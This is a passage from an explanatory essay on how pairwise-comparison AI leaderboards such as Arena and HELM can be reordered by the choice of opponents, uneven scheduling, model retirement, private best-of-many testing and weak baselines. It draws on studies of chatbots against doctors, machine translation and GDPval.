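The same thing happens with real models on WildBench. Gemini 1.5 Flash leads Llama 3 70B by 2.1 points when their scores are averaged over two baselines, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Adding Llama 2 70B as a third baseline reverses their order and puts Llama 3 70B ahead by 0.5 points, though that lead is far too small to show that it is the better model.

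The reversal can't happen if the judges' preferences satisfy the strict form of strong stochastic transitivity, because every term in the formula then favours the head-to-head winner. A reversal needs at least one opponent against which the head-to-head loser does better than the winner does.

### Why a Bradley–Terry fit doesn't help

The Bradley–Terry formula itself satisfies Luce's strict condition, because the predicted odds between A and B depend only on their two scores. But the scores come from fitting the formula to all the votes, including those on C. When every pair has the same number of votes, the best-fitting scores are those for which each system's predicted total of wins equals its actual total:

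$$\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}} = \sum_{j \ne i} P(i,j) \quad \text{for every system } i$$

In a balanced round robin, a Bradley–Terry fit always ranks systems in the same order as their average win rates. Suppose B's actual win total is higher than A's. If the fit gave B a lower score than A, the formula would predict that B loses to A more often than not and does worse than A against every other opponent, so B's predicted total would be lower than A's. But each system's predicted total has to match its actual total, so B must have the higher score.

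For the 55/60/80 example, the fit looks like this:

| Pair | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 46.5% |
| A against C | 60% | 68.5% |
| B against C | 80% | 71.5% |

B ends up about 25 Elo points above A, and all three predictions are wrong by 8.5 percentage points.

### What copies of a system do to a ranking

Adding several copies of an opponent already in the pool can change the order of two other systems. Near-copies are common in AI because developers release minor updates and many people fine-tune the same open model.

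In the earlier circular example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two comparisons out of three. The table shows what happens if someone adds a copy of one system, which splits its comparisons evenly with the original:

| Pool | A's average | B's average | C's average | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 50% | 50% | Three-way tie |
| With a second A | 50% | 44% | 56% | C |
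| With a second B | 56% | 50% | 44% | A |
| With a second C | 44% | 56% | 50% | B |

The copied system's score stays the same. The system that beats it gains, because it now has two opponents that it beats, and the system that loses to it falls behind.

Copying a system can also help its developer. In the 55/60/80 example, B leads A because of its results against C. Each copy of A adds another opponent that usually beats B. With two extra copies of A in the pool, A and B tie at 53.75%. With three, A leads by 53% to 52%, even though A has not improved and its average has fallen. A developer in this position has a reason to enter several variants, as some have done privately on Arena.

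Copies cause a different problem when people choose one favourite from a list. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed this out in 1960, and transport researchers illustrate it with buses. In their example, half the commuters in a town drive and half take a red bus. If a blue bus that is otherwise identical is added, the drivers should keep driving and the bus passengers should split between the two buses. Luce's rule instead predicts that a third of commuters will use each option, because it keeps the numbers of drivers and red-bus passengers equal.

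Rajput and colleagues tested this on Jev by adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The right answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's rule predicted a fall to about 49%. But the two wordings of the wrong answer split the remainder unevenly, with the paraphrase receiving only about a third.

Pairwise comparison prevents this kind of vote splitting because A is compared with B and with B's copy separately. The copies can still give one opponent extra weight in the average, though some rating methods are designed to cancel that.

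### Mean win rate on HELM

The same arithmetic can reorder systems even without preference judgments. Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests models on tasks such as answering questions and summarising news articles. The tasks use different measures, so averaging their raw scores wouldn't make sense. HELM instead calculated the share of other models that a model outscored on each task, then averaged those shares across tasks to get the model's "mean win rate".

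Suppose model X outscores model Y on two tasks out of three. With no other models in the table, X has a mean win rate of 67% and Y has 33%. Two weaker models then join. They come last on the first two tasks, but on the third they score below Y and above X:

| Task | Order of the four models | X's win rate | Y's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, then the newcomers | 100% | 67% |
| 2 | X, Y, then the newcomers | 100% | 67% |
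| 3 | Y, the newcomers, then X | 0% | 100% |
| Average | | 67% | 78% |

Y is now ahead, although neither model's score has changed on any task. Adding the new models made X's one bad result, on the third task, count for more. This would have happened even if X had trailed Y by only a tenth of a point on that task, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of a win.

This is known in voting theory as the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. In HELM, the tasks act as the voters. The average win rate in a preference round robin with consistent judges is also a Borda count, with the prompts as voters.

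HELM's developers later changed the method. Their HELM Capabilities leaderboard, launched in 2025, puts every task's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranks models by the mean. Adding a model can't change another model's mean score, and a large lead counts for more than a small one. But a task on which scores vary widely can now dominate the ranking.

### Choosing the candidates

In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1992), John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked what an election's organiser could achieve by adding candidates. They assumed the organiser knows how everyone will vote and can't change anyone's preferences, but can pick extra candidates from a list.

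The answer depends on the voting rule. If the winner has to beat every rival head to head, new candidates can't make a losing candidate win, because that candidate will still lose to the same rival. A newcomer can at most beat the current winner, leaving the election without one. If each voter names one favourite and the most popular candidate wins, new candidates can change the result by splitting votes. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that choosing which candidates to add to get a desired result is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

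That difficulty offers little protection on an AI leaderboard. An evaluator with ten optional systems has only 1,024 possible pools, and a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. Putting B ahead of A on average win rate doesn't require a search, because each opponent's contribution in the formula above is the same whatever else is in the pool. The evaluator can add every system against which B does better than A.

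An evaluator can also change which system is ahead by accident. Old and small models are cheap to run, so an evaluator may include many of them. The leaderboard will then favour whichever system beats weak opponents most reliably, even if that system loses to its closest competitor.

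## Who decides which systems meet on a public leaderboard, and does it matter?

Arena decides how often any two systems meet on its leaderboard by setting the odds of drawing each one and choosing when to stop showing it. If the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe the votes well, these choices can change which system ranks first.

### How Arena draws pairs and retires systems

Arena shows strong systems more often than weak ones. In a public reply to critics in 2025, it said it favours the best models from any developer because this gives visitors a better experience. That reason is sensible, since people come for free answers and few would return if most answers came from the weaker half of several hundred systems. Readers also care most about the top of the table, where the gaps are small and take many votes to measure.

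A modest change in how often systems are drawn causes a larger change in how often particular pairs meet. If a platform drew both sides of a comparison independently and made a few favourites three times as likely to be drawn as each of the other systems, any two favourites would meet nine times as often as any two ordinary systems.

Which systems meet on a leaderboard also depends on which ones are retired. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rule that applied in early 2025. Arena could retire a system after 3,000 votes if the same series had two more recent models "and/or" if more than three providers offered a strictly better model at the same price or less. The wording doesn't make clear whether one condition is enough, and a model's price varies between the companies that host it. Arena also doesn't control some retirements, because developers shut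 down their old models.

A retired system collects no new votes, but its old votes still affect other systems' scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the calculation includes comparisons with systems no longer on the leaderboard because those comparisons provide information about the systems still listed.

### What an uneven schedule does to the scores

Take the earlier cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time. The table shows the Bradley–Terry scores, in Elo points relative to the average, when one pair meets three times as often as the others and every vote counts equally:

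| Pair that meets most often | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| A and B | +33 | −33 | 0 | A |
| B and C | 0 | +33 | −33 | B |
| C and A | −33 | 0 | +33 | C |

The judges behave identically in all four rows. Whoever sets the schedule can pick the winner.

Suppose A and B meet 300 times and the other pairs 100 times each. A wins 200 comparisons against B and 33 against C, or 58% of its total. B wins 42% of its total and C wins 50%. The fit has to reproduce these overall win rates, so it puts A 33 points above C and 67 above B. It then predicts that A beats C 55% of the time, but A loses two-thirds of those comparisons. It also predicts that C beats B 55% of the time, but B wins two-thirds of those. Its prediction is closest for A and B, the pair with the most votes.

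Xing proves a general version of this. When win rates are fairly close to 50%, the fitted scores are approximately those that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\big[\ell_{ij} - (\beta_i - \beta_j)\big]^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that are between systems $i$ and $j$, $\ell_{ij}$ is the log odds that $i$ wins, and $\beta$ is a system's score. If the log odds add up to zero around every loop, some set of scores makes every bracket zero, and the weights make no difference. If they don't, some error has to remain, and the weights determine which pairs bear it. (In the example the approximation gives leads of 34 and 69 points, against the exact 33 and 67.)

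A 67% cycle is far stronger than anything in the Arena data described earlier. With a 52% cycle and the same three-to-one schedule, A would lead C by about 4 points and B by about 8. Those leads are still comparable to the 7-point gap between first and second place on Arena's November text leaderboard.

### Equal weights are a choice too

These examples count every vote equally, but Arena gives frequent comparisons less weight, much as Chiang and colleagues did. In July 2025, it introduced what it calls an improved weighting scheme. If the weights work pair by pair, the 300 votes on A and B count for no more than 100 votes on another pair, and the three systems tie again. But the few votes on a rarely compared pair now carry a lot of weight, so the margins of error grew and more systems ended up tied.

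Giving every pair of systems equal weight isn't neutral either. In the 55/60/80 example, A beats B head to head, but equal weights put B about 25 points ahead. If A and B meet three times as often as the other pairs and each vote counts once, A finishes about 10 points ahead. Here a platform that keeps pairing its two best systems ranks them in the right order, and reweighting the votes so that each pair counts equally reverses that order.

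The two methods suit different purposes. Someone choosing between the leading systems might prefer a fit dominated by contests among them. The reweighted fit comes closer to measuring which system does best against the whole pool, so it depends more on which other systems are included.

### An audit of two million comparisons

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers, and tracked Arena's leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025. They combined data Arena had released with its past published rankings, and collected another 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025.

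Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which develops language models and had entered several on the leaderboard. They disclose this prominently. The project began after they noticed that Aya Expanse, one of Cohere's models, seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals. They asked Arena about it in November 2024 and learned during those discussions that some developers were testing several model versions privately.

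The audit's main figure for sampling is the largest share of a day's comparisons that included any one of a developer's models. It reached 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but only 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. The audit counted about 38 public models that were still active. Since each comparison involves two models, an even draw would have put each model in about 5% of comparisons.

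Maximum rates exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Over three months, 5,800 comparisons average about 65 a day, so the highest daily share is partly luck, and a developer with more models has more chances at a lucky day. Luck can hardly explain a tenfold difference, but Arena's preference for strong models could explain much of it. Showing favouritism towards particular companies would require comparing equally strong models from different developers, which maximum rates don't do. The sampling was still very uneven, and Singh and colleagues say it conflicted with a December 2024 policy in which Arena committed to a consistent rate across models.

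The audit found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues call the 205 "silently deprecated", but at least nine of them must have been on the official list, since 205 and 47 add up to 252. Even if all 47 were among the 205, at least 158 models had almost stopped appearing without notice. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of models with openly available weights. This modest difference matters less for the rankings than the fact that most of the pool had almost stopped collecting votes.

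### When a system retires and the prompts change

Retiring models wouldn't bias a Bradley–Terry fit if the formula held and visitors kept making the same kinds of requests, but their requests change. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 16% by December 2024. A model that left in 2023 was therefore judged on mostly English prompts, while its successors were also judged on the later mix.

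The researchers simulated what this can do to a ranking:

1. They created four models, A to D, and two types of task, with a separate chance of winning for each pair on each task. B, for instance, beats D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second.
2. In the first phase they simulated 1,000 comparisons, mostly on the first task.
3. In the second phase they simulated another 1,000, moving gradually towards the second task.
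4. They ran the second phase once with all four models and once without D, then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the whole record each time.

Retiring D changed the entire order. B and C ranked higher than when D stayed, and A and D ranked lower.

B's record against D shows why. If each phase had used only one task and B had met D equally often in both, B would have won 55% of those comparisons. With D gone after the first phase, B's win rate against it stays at 90%, which reflects only the old prompts. The reweighting that Arena adopted in 2025 can't correct this, because no weighting of those votes can show how B and D compare on the new prompts.

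Singh and colleagues treat the order with all four models present as the true one, which is debatable because it averages over old and new prompts, and someone choosing a model today would care mainly about the new ones. They also invented the win rates for the simulation, and few real pairs of models are likely to swing from 90% to 20%. The simulation proves that retirement can reorder the remaining systems, but it can't be used to estimate how many places on the real leaderboard have changed this way.

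A second simulation, using seven models with known strengths and 2,000 comparisons, tested what happens when some pairs of models never meet. When every model could meet every other, the fit recovered the correct order. When each model met only a few of the others, the fit put the four weakest in the wrong order. If two groups of models have never met, the votes contain no information about how the groups compare. Even if they have met, the fit has no finite solution when one group won every comparison between them.

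Singh and colleagues warn that heavy retirement could split Arena's record in this way, but they don't show that it has. Keeping old comparisons in the calculation makes a complete split less likely, because a model active in both 2024 and 2025 links the opponents it met in each year. But a long chain of such links still passes on the errors in each link, including those caused by changing prompts.

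### Picking the best of many tries

The audit's most widely discussed finding was that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 unreleased variants on the main leaderboard before launching Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. The researchers identified the variants by asking each anonymous model who had made it, so some attributions may be wrong.

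A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits in two ways. It learns which variant people prefer, and it tends to pick one whose score was raised by chance. The second benefit exists even if all the variants are identical. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same version of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

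The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, about 20 points either way for each score, as Arena pointed out in its rebuttal. But a developer who can discard the lower score is exploiting that margin of error, so the example supports the researchers' point.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. These can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ, and that they chose this number arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new votes arrive.

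A rough calculation supports Arena's figure of 11 Elo points. A score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest scorer among 50 identical systems will on average score 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, above its true score. Ties reduce the error a little, so 11 is plausible.

The bonus from luck fades more slowly than Arena implies, though. If the first 3,000 votes stay in the calculation and count as much as later ones, 2,000 new votes reduce an 11-point bonus only to 6.6 points, and it takes 9,000 to bring it below 3. A system that leaves the leaderboard soon after launch therefore still has most of its bonus when it leaves.

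Real differences between variants don't fade, and Arena thinks everyone benefits when it helps developers find their best model. That is fair if the public gets the model that voters liked. In Meta's case the public didn't, at least at first. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for inspection and added the public version to the leaderboard.

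### Arena's reply, point by point

The criticisms and replies are easier to weigh once they are separated by the kind of problem involved:

| Criticism | Arena's reply | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers' models appear far more often | Arena shows the best models more, whoever made them | Choice of opponents |
| Many models disappear without notice | Arena will explain retirement more clearly and mark retired models | Choice of opponents |
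| Only a few favoured developers test many variants | Any developer may, if Arena has the capacity. Large ones build more models. Cohere itself had nine tests in early 2025 | Best of many tries |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | Arena published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 | Best of many tries |
| Private testing can add 100 points | The real gain is about 11 points, and it fades | Best of many tries |
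| Identical models get different scores | The difference is within the margin of error | Best of many tries |
| Open models account for only 8.8% of the leaderboard | The figure is 40.9% if models such as Llama and Gemma count as open | Access to data |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | That result comes from Arena-Hard, not from human votes | Access to data |

Arena was right about both facts on data access. The published paper now separates the two kinds of open model, and its figures add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's. The 112% comes from an experiment with a small Cohere model. As the share of Arena data in its training rose from zero to 70%, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative increase of 112%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, did not improve. The experiment shows that a developer can train for the kind of prompt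 that Arena's visitors write, but not how much that would change a model's standing on Arena.

Arena has better figures for the effect of pure luck in private testing, but its claim of equal treatment is harder to accept in full. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs, and if few developers know they can test privately, the option mostly helps those few. The published policy may have been clear about unreleased models without making it obvious that a developer could enter 27 at once.

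Arena's reply is weakest on the choice of opponents. Arena gave a good reason for showing strong models more often, but that reason doesn't show that the uneven schedule has no effect on the scores. It didn't dispute the count of 205 inactive models or address the simulation in which retiring one model reorders the rest. The public argument was mostly about the 27 variants, where the bias from luck is small and shrinks with more votes. The effects of the schedule may also be small, but collecting more votes on the same schedule doesn't remove them.

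### What Arena has changed since

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes: a ban on withdrawing scores, a public limit on private variants (they suggest three at a time), equal retirement rates for open and proprietary models, a sampling rule based on statistical uncertainty, and a full list of removed models.

Arena adopted parts of this. It first promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel. The "preliminary" label it introduced in September 2025 covers any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but remains until there are "enough fresh votes", which is a less definite threshold. The changelog also records some retirements, such as the removal of Meta's Muse Spark from the coding leaderboard in June 2026, and directs readers to a public list for the others. It announces no ban on withholding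 the scores of variants that a developer decides not to release.

Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of the sessions in which a visitor chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly drawn models, and it began counting those votes in May. This changes both the prompts and how models are paired. The votes come from conversations already under way, which tend to involve longer and harder requests, coding and detailed instructions. Models retired before March were never compared on this mix, which is the same situation as in the simulation with model D.

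The model the visitor was already chatting with can also influence these comparisons. Arena found that once visitors have read its answers, a competitor from the same company has an advantage. It also found a bias towards the answer on the left. Arena now estimates both effects in the Bradley–Terry fit and removes them from the scores. The correction is reasonable, but it assumes the advantage is the same size for every company.

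### Scale's sampling rule

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, launched a competing leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. It uses a sampling rule that Chiang and colleagues had proposed for Chatbot Arena, and that Singh and colleagues say they saw no evidence of Arena using. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the chance of drawing a pair as

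$$P(\text{pair}) \propto \sqrt{\frac{V}{N}} - \sqrt{\frac{V}{N+1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the pair has met and $V$ is the estimated variance of its result, which is highest for an even contest. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate and the second is what it would be after one more vote. The rule therefore favours pairs about which another vote would teach the most. Of two equally close pairs, one that has met 100 times is about eight times as likely to come up as one that has met 400 times.

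The rule doesn't depend on which company made a model or how pleasant its answers are to read. But Scale can't follow it exactly, because Showdown runs inside an ordinary chat application. The user picks a model and is occasionally invited to compare its next answer with another model's, so one side of every comparison is the user's current model. Scale draws a set of pairs by the formula, then waits for someone who is already using one of the models in a pair. The resulting schedule is more even than the models' popularity, which heavily favoured GPT-4.1.

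This arrangement also affects who judges. If most comparisons between A and B come from people who had chosen A, the result partly reflects the tastes of A's users. Scale includes a term in its fit for whether a model was the one already in use. That term can remove a general advantage for the current model, but not a difference in taste between A's users and B's users.

Scale is stricter about removals. It lists only publicly available models, keeps each score up for at least 30 days, and promises 30 days' notice with a visible countdown before removing a model. It launched with 13 entries, which form only 78 pairs, so it was much easier to cover evenly than Arena. Scale refuses to share the votes behind its rankings with outsiders, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test but impossible for anyone else to recalculate the scores.

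### What nobody outside can check

Arena now earns its money from the industry it ranks. In September 2025, it began selling evaluations based on visitors' feedback to model developers and other businesses, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (investors listed in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). The investment-research firm Sacra notes that Arena's growth depends on how actively AI labs test and release models.

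Arena therefore has a financial reason to welcome heavy testing by large developers, but it also has a strong reason to protect its reputation for fairness, because a leaderboard that nobody trusts is worth little. There is no evidence that paying customers get more favourable opponents or retirement dates for their models, but outsiders can't rule it out because they don't have the full record of votes.

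Singh and colleagues found that the data Arena releases exclude comparisons involving private variants, and Arena also removes repeated prompts and suspicious votes before publication. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data on its own model. Researchers can use such samples to test whether the Bradley–Terry formula fits, as Xing did, but they can't recalculate the current leaderboard with different weights to see which models change rank.

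It is also unclear whether votes on unreleased variants affect the leaderboard scores. Arena says it counts comparisons with systems missing from the leaderboard, such as retired ones. If unreleased variants count too, a developer that tests 27 similar models adds all 27 to the pool, and their opponents' scores depend partly on how they do against those models.

Arena could settle most of these questions without publishing any prompts by releasing a monthly table of each pair's wins, losses and ties, its chance of being drawn, and the weight its votes received. Anyone could then refit the scores under another schedule. With 427 systems, the table would have at most 90,951 rows, and far fewer in practice because most pairs of systems are never active in the same month.

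## How does a weak opponent make a system look better than it is?

A weaker opponent raises a system's win rate just as improving the system would. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a system wins 50% of comparisons against an equally strong baseline, 64% against one 100 Elo points weaker, and 76% against one 200 points weaker.

A weak baseline is an opponent clearly worse than the best available alternative. It may be an outdated model, as text-davinci-003 soon became on AlpacaEval, or a good model that the evaluator has set up badly, for instance without the tools it normally uses. A human baseline may come from people who were in a hurry or lacked information they would have on the job. Evaluators can also pick a fair opponent and then run the comparison in a way that hides its strengths.

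Beating a weak baseline shows only that judges prefer the system to that opponent on those prompts. It doesn't show how the system compares with a stronger opponent, or with another system that also beats the baseline.

### Doctors on Reddit

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with volunteer doctors on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum, where moderators check doctors' credentials. The researchers randomly selected 195 questions from October 2022 that a doctor had answered, and gave them to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) that December. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers, shown in random order, without knowing who had written which.

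Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the doctor's in 78.6% of the 585 judgments. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors' answers. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

The doctors wrote 52 words on average, and ChatGPT wrote 211. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor wrote three sentences, saying that it sounded fine, that the eye needed flushing, and that Poison Control could help, and included the phone number. ChatGPT wrote three paragraphs about rinsing the eye and when to seek help. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's answer, although only the doctor had mentioned Poison Control.

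A doctor replying to a stranger on Reddit has no medical records, no pay and no continuing responsibility for the patient, so the reply is probably a poor guide to what the same doctor would write to a patient at work. Ayers and colleagues say the study's main limitation is its use of forum exchanges. They also note that the judges were co-authors of the paper, that longer answers may have seemed more empathetic, and that nobody checked the answers separately for accuracy.

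The researchers tested whether ChatGPT's lead depended on how much the doctor had written. Its win rate fell to 71.4% against replies longer than the median and to 62.0% against the longest quarter, which implies that it won about 86% against the shorter half. ChatGPT still beat the longest quarter of replies, but its lead there was less than half as large, at about 85 Elo points compared with about 225 over all the replies.

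Later studies that used Reddit replies reached the same result. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality and empathy. They also rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a doctor had written them, regardless of who actually had.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* had assessors rate each answer separately in ten areas of quality, which shows how good the baseline itself was. The baseline was doctors' replies on Reddit, and at least 45% of their ratings were negative in nine of the ten areas. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than 90% positive ratings in nine areas, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in seven. Beating a baseline that assessors rate this poorly shows little about how good a current model is.

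### Doctors with more time and support

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test against a much stronger human baseline. At Hannover Medical School's drug information centre in Germany, doctors and pharmacists answer colleagues' questions about medication. They draft each answer, discuss it with a senior doctor and send it only once that doctor approves, which typically takes between 30 minutes and two hours. The researchers put 70 of these questions to ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 and asked three doctors to compare its answers with the centre's.

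The three judges preferred the centre's answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases. ChatGPT won 3 of 210 judgments, or 1.4%, compared with 78.6% in the Reddit study. Its answers were again longer, with a median of 186 words against 77, so longer answers don't always win. The most experienced judge found factual errors in 56% of ChatGPT's answers and 17% of the centre's. For example, ChatGPT described the antibiotic component tazobactam as a sedative.

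The Hannover study differed from the Reddit study in more than its baseline. Its questions came almost entirely from doctors, and most concerned complicated individual patients. The researchers entered them in German, with unexplained medical abbreviations, and gave ChatGPT no further instructions. The judges, who were again co-authors, recognised ChatGPT's answers almost every time. Krichevsky and colleagues describe a Danish study by Helgestad and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 did at least as well as a similar hospital service on 39 of 49 questions. Those judges knew which answers came from the chatbot, but the result is still a reason not to attribute the whole difference between Reddit and Hannover to the doctors.

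ChatGPT can still have an advantage in empathy when the human baseline improves. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* used 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer patients. Sixty-four patients gave ChatGPT-4 an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the specialists 2.70, according to the later review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

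*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) found that AI scored significantly higher for empathy than health professionals in 13 of 15 studies. Only four of the 15 relied on Reddit. However, every comparison used text alone, so doctors couldn't show concern through tone of voice or facial expression. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians' answers, but its brief answers did not.

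OpenAI used a stronger human baseline when it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in 2026. Its new test, HealthBench Professional, scores answers against criteria written by doctors. The human answers came from doctors in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and web access, according to the abstract on Wizwand. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 and the doctors scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

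OpenAI designed the test and sells the product, but it chose tasks that were difficult for its own recent models, which should have made the test harder for GPT-5.4 than for the doctors. The scores measure how well an answer meets a list of criteria, not which answer people prefer, and a longer answer may meet more of the criteria. Even so, the result is far better evidence that a model can outperform doctors at written clinical work than another comparison in which a model beats Reddit replies.

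### Was machine translation as good as human translation?

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported that a machine translation system had reached "human parity", which it defines as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of machine and human translations.

Under this definition, a weak test makes parity easier to reach. If people truly prefer the human translation 55% of the time, a test with 200 pairwise comparisons would miss that difference about 70% of the time, and the developer could announce parity. A test with 1,000 comparisons would miss it only about 10% of the time. Inattentive judges and mediocre human translations also favor the machine by making a difference harder to detect.

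Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the claim by showing people either isolated sentences or whole documents. People preferred the human translation more strongly when they saw whole documents. Some mistakes are hard or impossible to notice in a single sentence. If a system spells a person's name two ways, for instance, each sentence may look fine by itself. Judging sentence by sentence therefore hides one of the human translator's advantages, even if the human translation is excellent.

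*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho et al., 2018) examined the same claim of parity between machine and human translation. It found evidence against parity once texts that had been translated into Chinese were excluded, leaving only those originally written in Chinese. Professional translators were also better than non-experts at telling human and machine translations apart, and the human translations used as the baseline had problems. The systems of 2018 are obsolete, but an evaluator can still produce a tie by using judges who can't tell the outputs apart.

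### Professionals' work in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has one of the more carefully made human baselines. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers, with an average of 14 years' experience. Fewer than one in ten applicants contributed. Each professional wrote a task based on their own work and supplied the human answer, such as a finished report or spreadsheet. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The main results cover 220 tasks, which took the professionals almost seven hours each on average.

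Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the models' work with the human answer, without labels showing who made each piece. Each comparison took over an hour. The graders sometimes ranked more than two pieces at once, so a third could in principle have acted as a decoy. They may also have recognized some models by their habits, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

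This is a much better baseline than a quick reply on a forum. The professionals probably had an advantage, since whoever wrote the task knew exactly what they wanted. But each human answer is one person's work and may not be the best the profession can produce. Two professionals who judged the same pair also agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half agreement.

The paper's best-known result is that Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. This figure counts a tie as a full win, while the usual win rate counts it as half. If 10% of the comparisons were ties, Claude would have won 37.6% outright, and its usual win rate would be 42.6%. The professionals would have won or tied 62.4%.

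Both sides can score above 50% on this measure because ties count for both. If each side wins 40% of comparisons and the other 20% are ties, each has "won or tied" 60%. A model has caught up with the professionals only when it wins as often as it loses, which requires a score of 50% plus half the share of ties. A score just above 50% therefore overstates the model's performance more when there are more ties.

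The models in that paper are more than a year old and much weaker than today's, but the paper still shows how much a result can depend on what the model is compared with. GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than the professionals. But checking its work took 109 minutes on average, and someone has to redo the work when it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional who tries GPT-5 once, and does the task by hand whenever the model's answer loses to the human one, would be only 1.12 times as fast as one working without AI, and that a professional using GPT-4o the same way would be slower than one without AI.

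### Beating the previous model

When a company launches a model, it may report that people prefer it to the company's previous one. The opponent is then a system that the company itself considers ready for replacement. GDPval's results for OpenAI's models can be used to estimate how much such a choice matters. GPT-5 beat the professionals' work in 39.0% of comparisons, o3 in 35.2%, o4-mini in 29.1% and GPT-4o in 12.5%. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds and a tie counts as a loss, GPT-5's win rates would look like this:

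| GPT-5's opponent | GPT-5's win rate |
|---|---|
| Professionals | 39% (measured) |
| o3 | 54% (estimated) |
| o4-mini | 61% (estimated) |
| GPT-4o | 82% (estimated) |

The odds against GPT-4o, for example, are 39/61 divided by 12.5/87.5, or about 4.5 to 1. These estimates are rough, and any similarity between OpenAI's models would probably push the true win rates further from 50%.

A company could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. This model lost to the professionals more often than it won, but advertising it as "preferred to our previous model 82% of the time" would suggest that it has few rivals.

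The same problem arises when the main competitor is another company's model. Suppose a new model wins 60% of comparisons with its predecessor, a lead of about 70 Elo points. If the competitor's model was 100 points ahead of that predecessor, it is still about 30 points ahead of the new model and should beat it about 54% of the time.

A new model can beat its predecessor without being more capable. GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers beat its ordinary ones on AlpacaEval, so a company could launch the same model with longer answers and report a win. A comparison with the predecessor is more convincing if the company also reports answer lengths and results against at least one current competitor.

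### Whoever pays for the trial wins

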